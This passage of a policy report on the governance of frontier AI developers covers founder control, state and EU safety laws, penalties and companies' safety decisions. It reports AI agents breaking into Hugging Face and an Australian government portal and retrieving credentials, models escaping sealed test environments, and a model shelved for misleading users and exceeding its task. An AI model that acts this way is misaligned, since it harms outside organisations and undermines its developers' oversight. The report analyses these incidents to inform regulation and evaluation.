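| Meta | 17% | 44% | 52% |
| Alphabet | 18% | 37% | 43% |

Without the founders' votes, Meta's proposal would have come close to passing and Alphabet's would probably have failed. Microsoft and Apple, which have no controlling founder, offer a rough comparison. A similar proposal won about 21% of the vote at Microsoft in late 2023, and one asking Apple to report on its use of AI won about 37% in early 2024. Founder control at Meta and Alphabet therefore usually reduces a large minority to a small one, and only occasionally defeats a majority.

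American shareholder proposals are nearly always advisory, so a company could ignore one that passed. Boards still pay attention when a proposal wins 40% of the vote, because directors worry about re-election. Meta's directors don't have this worry, because Mark Zuckerberg alone decides whether they keep their seats.

The proposals asked for reports, so a majority in favour would not by itself have made any model safer. Some of the investors who voted for them were probably more worried about lawsuits and reputation than about the public, but either concern can lead investors to raise the same problem. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims on that subject, The Straits Times reports. Nobody can know whether Meta would have acted sooner if Zuckerberg had held ordinary shares,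 but the outside shareholders had identified a problem that harmed others and proved very expensive for the company.

### Whether insulation protects safety

The case for insulating founders from shareholders is that they can accept lower returns to prevent harm to outsiders without fearing a hostile takeover or a campaign to replace them. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 partly over how to develop AI safely, and they have warned shareholders that they may put their mission first. If founders like these are in charge, giving investors more votes could well make the company less careful.

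The best reply to the case for insulating developers from shareholder votes is that votes were never the main source of commercial pressure. Anthropic's suppliers expect payment whoever elects the board, its customers can leave, and its staff hold shares they would like to be worth more. The founders have about $166 billion at stake. Insulation removes investors' formal right to object, which no other group has, and leaves the other pressures in place. It does help prevent investors from replacing cautious leaders with reckless ones, but nobody has yet tried to do that at a frontier developer through a shareholder vote.

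People who want ordinary voting rights argue that controllers make mistakes and change their minds, and that someone should be able to remove them when they do. Diversified funds might also intervene to protect their other holdings. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's warning that the interests of the founders and the Trust may differ from those of other shareholders.

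However, shareholders have rarely used their votes to make a technology company safer. The largest funds tend to support management, and most shareholder proposals on AI fail even at companies where every share has equal voting power. At Anthropic, the Trust may be a better check than shareholders would be, because its members have no money at stake and can replace a majority of the board.

On balance, insulation seems to make a developer's conduct depend more on the character of its controllers. Trusting a particular group of founders may be reasonable today, but the arrangements will last long after anyone's knowledge of those people is out of date. Anthropic's founders can lose their Class F votes by leaving, by selling nearly all their shares or by dissolving the company that holds the votes. None of these conditions depends on whether they keep their safety promises.

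## The duties frontier developers owe to regulators today

Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they wrote. Breaking a safety promise can therefore be illegal, even though Anthropic's founders can do it without losing a vote. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. Congress has passed nothing comparable, so federal officials have relied on voluntary agreements and on older powers meant for other purposes.

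### Who must do what

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million of yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Attorney General; $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
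| New York RAISE Act | The same | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly the same | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Nearly identical enforcement to the other two states | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 |
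| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk" | Document the model; for systemic risk, also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | European Commission; 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the state laws as an apparently coordinated set in which California requires transparency, New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds an audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the laws' shared template as the basis for a national standard.

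According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased weights. The law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. Requiring compliance turns a voluntary promise into a regulated duty, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise little. A developer can change an inconvenient commitment as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

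New York's version is slightly more demanding. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a detailed description of how the developer "handles" it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

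A developer that has trained a large enough model but earns less than $500 million a year must still report critical incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But it faces no fine under SB 53 or the RAISE Act for breaking these rules, because the penalties in both laws apply only to large developers. xAI reached the top three within seventeen months of its founding, so a company could well reach the frontier before it earns $500 million a year.

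### What the regulator gets to see

A developer must publish its report on a new model no later than the model's release, so California's officials may learn about the model when everyone else does. For unreleased models, they receive confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Since the median lead at the frontier lasts about seven weeks, a different developer could have the most capable model by the next summary. A developer in California may choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

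SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which is a narrow category. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. They also include a loss of control or a theft of model weights that kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls also counts, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

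OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face. Unless the damage was enormous, the break-in would probably count as an incident under the law only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers deliberately limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The result is less information about near misses, which could have helped build the safety record that frontier developers lack.

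Employees may fill some of the gap. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who assess or manage these risks for reporting a serious danger. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who complained and quarterly reports to directors. Illinois requires a similar channel with the same updates and reports, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as going beyond California's. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

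### New York's register and Illinois's auditors

New York comes closest to licensing frontier developers. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement names the company, its contacts and its main owners. This is a registration rather than a permit, because the office does not have to judge whether a model is safe.

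The levy should help the office afford experts, and a developer cannot withhold the money from an inspector it dislikes. A regulator funded by only a handful of companies could still become too close to them.

New York requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. OpenAI would therefore have to name at least its Foundation and Microsoft. A listed company must name only owners of 50% or more. Anthropic's founders hold most of the general votes but own far less than half of the company, so its statement might name nobody. Investors can find the same information in its prospectus, but the New York form covers ownership rather than control, which would be more useful to know.

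Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. Advocates wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but MultiState notes that it did not survive in either law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes the Illinois law as having developers hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did under the system that produced many false readings. The first audits are more than a year away.

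California is also addressing the quality of auditors. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the state will soon start designating and overseeing independent organisations that verify AI risks, the subject of SB 813. AB 1405 concerns the registration of AI auditors.

### Europe's broader rules

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers of all general-purpose models must document them, tell businesses that build on them what the models can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks and secure the models against theft.

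The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, powers that SB 53 does not give California. Dunne points out that European product law often relies on makers to declare that their own products comply, so Illinois may end up stricter about independent checking. He also expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with Europe's data protection rules, because running a separate system for each market is awkward.

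### What the fines are worth

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, an average of about $122 million a day, or $5.1 million an hour. At the nine-month pace, a full year would bring in $44.3 billion, and 3% of that is $1.3 billion.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 12 minutes |
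| New York, each later violation | $3 million | 36 minutes |
| EU, 3% of yearly turnover | About $1.3 billion | 11 days |

A developer could commit several violations at once, but it would take 122 fines at California's maximum to equal one day of Anthropic's revenue. By comparison, Ofwat fined Thames Water 0.75% of its relevant turnover over its dividends. The same share of Anthropic's nine-month revenue would be $249 million.

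Both states started with higher maximum fines. California's bill once had a maximum of $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even $30 million would be about six hours of Anthropic's revenue. The current state maximums are thousands of times smaller than the $5 billion fine needed in the invented example of a developer deciding whether to buy a safeguard, and the EU's maximum is about a quarter of that fine.

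A violation would probably cost a developer more than the small fines. Investors could sue a developer caught lying about its safety practices, and customers could leave. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place, so someone suing for negligence could cite the developer's own framework as evidence of what proper care required. But these consequences depend on someone discovering the violation, and no private person can sue under either state's law for a breach of the reporting and framework duties.

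There is little enforcement to judge yet. New York's law has not taken effect, Illinois's audits have not begun, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August. Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the most prominent case against a frontier developer, is only weeks old, and OpenAI contests it. Routine enforcement in California may be hard to follow because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must publish yearly summaries from 2027, but there are so few developers that it will have to keep the summaries vague to preserve anonymity.

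### Federal resistance to state law

The Trump administration wants to override much of this state law. Dunne recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a larger bill. That December, Trump signed an order threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money over their AI laws. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) found no indication by June that the White House had carried out either threat.

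SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception could matter for models that the armed forces buy.

### The order and the accord

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency is to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving selected partners access, and may choose those partners together with officials.

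Joint selection would address one complaint about Claude Mythos Preview, that Anthropic alone decided which companies could use it to find their own weaknesses. But the framework covers only cybersecurity, developers can decline to take part, and the order expressly rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same threshold to every company.

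The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is another promise, voluntary and without legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". He and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed up to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. If the developers wrote these terms into their frameworks under SB 53, California could penalise a breach. OpenAI's safety commitments to two attorneys general are firmer than the accord, because those officials agreed in return not to oppose the company's restructuring.

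### When the executive branch gives orders

Ramzanali and Lenhart write that in June the Commerce Department, citing national security, forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. It used export controls, which let the government restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations.

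This use of export controls was far more effective than any state fine, but it also departed from their usual purpose. Export controls address who receives a technology, while the public also needs to know whether a model is safe for people in the United States. They can also stop a domestic service if a developer sells access worldwide and cannot reliably separate foreign users from American ones.

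The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of intervention "presidential regulation". Ramzanali and Lenhart summarise their criticism that it is less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. The June episode fits this description fairly well. Anthropic had to suspend its models and then got permission to restore them through private talks, which left other developers with no general rule to follow. Officials might give a company they disliked worse terms for the same model, and anyone outside the talks would find this hard to prove.

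The government's best defence is that it needs to act quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* repeats Anthropic's claim that Mythos found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and warns that attackers could use such a model while hospitals and utilities are still repairing theirs. A rule that takes a year to write would come too late. Officials may also have intelligence that they cannot publish. The Transportation Security Administration acted quickly after the Colonial Pipeline attack, but it used a power Congress had given it for transport security.

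### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's terms barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop these restrictions, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an enemy might spy on or sabotage military systems.

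Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate statute. The rulings left Anthropic excluded from Defense Department contracts but able to work for other agencies. Both were interim, and neither settled whether the designation was lawful.

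The department's concern was reasonable. Ukraine's experience with Starlink shows the risk of letting a supplier decide which military operations can go ahead, and elected governments have a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights. But the department could have bought from someone else without calling Anthropic a security risk. The military was also still relying on the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a Washington Post report from early March that Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran.

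Anthropic was resisting a use it considered dangerous, so in this case government pressure discouraged caution. A strong regulator can also press developers to take more risk, which is a reason to pair its powers with published rules and a right of appeal.

### Would critical infrastructure status help?

Some campaigners, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, want the federal government to add AI to the sixteen sectors it designates as critical infrastructure. A 2001 federal statute defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

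The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed four tests for a new critical infrastructure sector. Its parts must provide common functions, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage its risks, and it must stand to gain from coordination with the government. AI seems to pass the test on existing rules easily, but whether its disruption would be debilitating is more debatable. OpenAI's twelve-hour outage in June 2025 was a nuisance rather than a national emergency, and many companies already pay for a second model. Americans for Responsible Innovation is more worried that a weakness in one model could spread to all the software built on it, and switching suppliers after an attack would not repair that software.

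Designating AI as critical infrastructure would mostly bring help, which CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists as incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often free of charge. Designation would not by itself let anyone set a safety standard or stop a release, which is why Americans for Responsible Innovation separately asks Congress for a power to set security baselines. Pipelines already had this status in 2021, but the security guidelines that applied to Colonial Pipeline were still voluntary.

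The help is also meant mainly to protect developers from attackers. That benefits the public, because a stolen model could do a great deal of harm, but it does little to prevent harm from a developer's own decisions. Officials who have declared a company vital may also be more reluctant to punish it, as regulators seem to be with public utilities.

The government is not yet persuaded that AI itself is critical infrastructure. GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called the things that make AI work, such as data centres and communications networks, "probably critical" but described AI itself as derived from them. Two former officials told CyberScoop that they expect frontier models or their developers to get that status eventually. One of them, Matt Hayden, predicted that agencies would fight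 over who leads. CISA may not need to settle that first, because a programme introduced in July lets its director add individual companies to existing sectors.

### Powers that regulators lack

Utility and nuclear regulators have several powers that no regulator yet holds over frontier developers.

| Power | Example elsewhere | Closest equivalent for frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve operation in advance | A nuclear reactor needs a licence | New York's disclosure statement, which does not assess the model |
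| Keep inspectors on site | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has them at every plant | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Require service to all eligible customers | Water companies must supply households | None |
| Set prices | Ofwat does so every five years | None |
| Restrict dividends | Thames Water needs Ofwat's approval to pay one | None |
| Keep a failed company's service running | Special administration | Ordinary bankruptcy, which puts creditors first |

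The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU. SB 53 gives California no such power, and the June suspension of Anthropic's models relied on export law. If an American regulator concluded on safety grounds alone that a model was too dangerous to sell, it would have to go to court or persuade the developer to withdraw it.

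## What developers did when safety cost them money

Regulators have few powers over frontier developers, so the companies made most of their safety decisions in 2026 without being ordered to. Those decisions are useful evidence of what the people in charge want. A developer probably shares some of a regulator's aims if it pays for caution that no law demands, but it may not if it drops a safeguard once it becomes expensive.

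No regulator is known to have required any of the decisions below, although California's SB 53 binds developers to their own published frameworks.

| Decision in 2026 | Cost of the cautious choice | Who decided | Who outside could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Possibly a long halt while rivals continued | The board, after consulting the Trust | Anyone could compare the two texts |
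| OpenAI tells Australia late about a breach (September) | Little money, some embarrassment | OpenAI | The agency, from its own logs |
| OpenAI pauses training (August and September) | Delayed research and extra computing | OpenAI | Almost nobody |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Lost sales | OpenAI | Almost nobody |
| Anthropic halts outside tests of hacking ability (August) | Delayed testing | Anthropic | Almost nobody |
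| Anthropic admits evaluators (October) | Staff time and a risk of leaks | Anthropic | The evaluators |

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards did not keep up with its models, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment. The version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed the commitment.

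Anthropic (2026) explained that it could no longer tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help someone build a weapon, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. It doubted that one company could build the strictest safeguards alone, citing the research organisation RAND's finding that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

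Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic kept its pledge while doing so was affordable. It introduced its current level of safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, then withdrew the pledge when it expected the next level to be much harder. A company that cared mainly about revenue would have made the same decision as one that sincerely believed a lone pause would make the world less safe, so the decision is weaker evidence of motive than its critics suggest. However, developers could use the argument about rivals to excuse almost anything, since each can point to a competitor that might be worse.

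The new policy still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither covers a close rival with poor safeguards, the situation in which a pause would cost Anthropic most. Since the median lead at the frontier lasts about seven weeks, Anthropic will rarely have the evidence that the first situation requires.

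These conditions may already matter. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said it looked as though Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Under the policy, however, Anthropic decides whether it has.

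The pledge was probably never a regulated duty, because Anthropic handles SB 53 through a separate compliance document. But many people had relied on it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard every developer's safety promises as worthless. That last view goes too far, since the policy did produce real safeguards. But such a promise is a poor substitute for a rule, because the company can withdraw it just before it becomes costly.

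### How Australia learned of a breach

On 18 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model assigned to research spending on skin medicines broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old records after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. The agency read the message the next day, confirmed the flaw four days after that and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. So OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay after the discovery, but the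 government added nine days.

Reporting the breach in August would have cost OpenAI almost nothing, so greed is an unlikely explanation for the delay. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts. His account is believable, but OpenAI had chances to speak sooner. On 18 August it published a long post about its new safeguards and the importance of transparency that did not mention Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the email, though Altman may not have known about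 the breach by then.

The first account was also incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). But in its public statement of 29 September, it said the model had retrieved some, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI has maintained throughout that the model saw no patient records. Services Australia searched its own logs to check what the model had done, so this is one of the few episodes in which an outsider could test the developer's account.

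HeadTopics reports that the breach broke no current Australian law, and that the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says the company tried to set a standard for its own "voluntary actions". He said it would welcome a legal duty to report, which would give it clear expectations. OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, so it could evidently report much faster once it decided to.

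The agency also had an interest in secrecy. Its head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. The government later commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, but released neither the findings nor the report (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Requiring developers to report incidents to the government would therefore not guarantee that the public hears about them.

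### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release. Other research continued. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, restarted it on 28 August.

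A second pause began on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause it set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and they found several previously unknown ways out. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company now trains its most advanced models with no internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. That restriction has outlasted the pause and may cost more, because a model trained only on stored pages may be worse at using live ones.

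OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Most of the known cost figures come from OpenAI itself. It estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said the computing for the Hugging Face investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records for other incidents. At that rate, a year's review would cost about $180 million. That is a lot for a safety project, but only about 1.3% of the $13.5 billion operating loss that OpenAI reportedly made in its latest quarter alone.

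Time was probably the larger loss. The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, roughly half of a typical lead at the frontier. But neither stopped all research, and OpenAI needed some of the repairs to protect itself. Agents that can escape from a test environment can also damage the company's systems or leak its secrets, so even a purely selfish developer would have paused for a while.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that it was willing to give up revenue. Qubit's *Üdv, az OpenAI biztonsági csapata* (2026) reports that in tests the model was more likely to mislead users and to exceed its task without permission. OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only an improvement, but by the end of November it was behind its own revenue targets. However, a model that ignores instructions is also a worse product, and business customers might have returned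 it quickly.

In Anthropic's own tests, Claude models reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and got into the systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Stopping those evaluations protected other people's computers, but outsiders learned less about what the models could do.

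### Whether the evaluators arrived

In September Dario Amodei proposed that AI developers take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with standing access. Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays and already ran a joint business group with. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

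The second arrangement looks more independent. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers were working inside the company, with laptops, desks and about the same access as its own risk staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and the design of its models, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. OpenAI had allowed evaluators to disclose less in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary that the company could redact, and the evaluators could not independently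 disclose what it had removed.

METR's November report on Anthropic was an early test of the arrangement. Anthropic let METR publish the uncomfortable finding that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress. But METR also said that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk had been redacted. Readers at least know that something important is missing, but they cannot judge those conclusions for themselves.

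Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks, which Anthropic itself used as a comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners.

When OpenAI last described its progress, in October, its embedded evaluators had not yet arrived. The company was still finalising contracts and promised details within weeks. That month it also dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this.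 Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but embedded evaluators depend on staff being willing to talk to them, and one of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to.

### Lobbying, elections and the employees' letter

If Anthropic withdrew its pledge only because rivals would not stop, it should want a regulator that could stop every developer. Its policy says that outside governance of all relevant developers would be the best solution, and in June Amodei called for binding rules like those for aircraft and drugs. A company's lobbying is therefore a better test of this argument than its pledge.

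OpenAI has also asked for regulation, but Altman favours a "lighter touch" and has said the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for the benefits. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Of course the government should regulate AI* argues that developers welcome only the rules they have designed. One of its examples is OpenAI's proposal to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of a federal standards agency, the main American overseer of AI. Virtually every AI company belongs to a consortium that advises the agency on standards. It is reasonable to fear that the industry will capture the agency, but expert agencies always have to consult industry, and a company can sincerely support a rule that also suits it.

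Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* that AI companies and their boosters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections. That total covers a whole industry and its supporters, who do not all want the same laws, so it cannot show what any one developer wanted from the spending. It does show how much they think is at stake. California's maximum fine is $1 million, a small fraction of what they spent, so the donors are presumably worried about much stronger rules than the present ones.

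Some of the pressure on developers comes from their own staff. Employees argued for caution in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and others resigned. CNBC reports that Amodei called for a slower pace after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears of an existential threat. The sequence suggests that staff influenced him, but he had warned about such dangers for years and may already have agreed with the researchers. Employees have more leverage than most outsiders because a developer cannot easily replace them. Many also own shares, so a long pause would cost them money too.

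### Why the companies were cautious

Concern for its reputation would explain much of what OpenAI did. The August pause followed weeks of bad publicity, and the apology to Australia came only after the prime minister had revealed the breach. It explains the September pause less well, because OpenAI stopped training on the day it found the problem, before there could be any public anger. Nor does it easily explain why the company told Services Australia about the breach, since Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered it by itself. Perhaps OpenAI feared that the story would come out later and look like a cover-up, but a company that cared only about appearances might have taken that chance.

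Fear of lawsuits probably played some part, because a developer that pauses and tells the people affected will look better in court than one that carries on. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An uninsured company has more to lose from moderate accidents, but liability adds little incentive to prevent the very largest ones because, as Shavell argued, a court cannot take more than the company has.

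Customers sometimes want the same caution as regulators; businesses, for example, do not want to buy software that breaks into other people's computers. But Anthropic kept its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons against the Pentagon's wishes, although no law required it to. It lost defence work, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the company's designation as a security risk. This is the best evidence that principle can outweigh revenue at a frontier developer. However, the refusal may have pleased staff and other customers, and it concerned how buyers use a model, not whether to slow its development.

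Developers may also act carefully to persuade governments that new laws are unnecessary. The White House accord in September fits this explanation, since it endorsed outside auditors without giving any agency power over them. OpenAI's support for compulsory reporting in Australia fits less well, although reporting would cost little for a company that already has a system for finding incidents, and the duty would also bind its competitors.

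These motives usually lead to the same decisions, so the record does not show which one caused them. The difference matters to a regulator mostly when the motives would lead to different decisions. Caution that depends on publicity will weaken where harm is invisible, and caution based on conviction will last only while the same people, or others like them, remain in charge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME in February that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In August, Altman said OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to DIGIT. Both companies had changed their position, or at least their emphasis, within the year.

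### Incidents that nobody reports

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developers. They decide which records to search, what counts as an incident and when to announce it. OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), so it will not find older breaches. OpenAI resumed training after the September pause but did not announce this until 23 October, more than three weeks later. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

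Judging developers by how many incidents they report can reward those that search less carefully. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents in a year. One searches hard, finds 80 and reports them all, while the other barely looks and reports five. The first appears 16 times as dangerous as the second, though they are equally dangerous. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. Anthropic's models may have behaved better there, or its search may have missed something.

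Decisions to go ahead are even harder to see. A company that pauses has good reason to say so, but one that considers pausing and decides against it usually leaves no public trace. The known pauses therefore probably make developers look more cautious than they are. Scandals make them look less cautious than they are, because newspapers report a break-in but not the thousands of tests that went as planned. Without access to internal records, nobody can say how far the two errors cancel out.

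### Whether it mattered that OpenAI was unlisted

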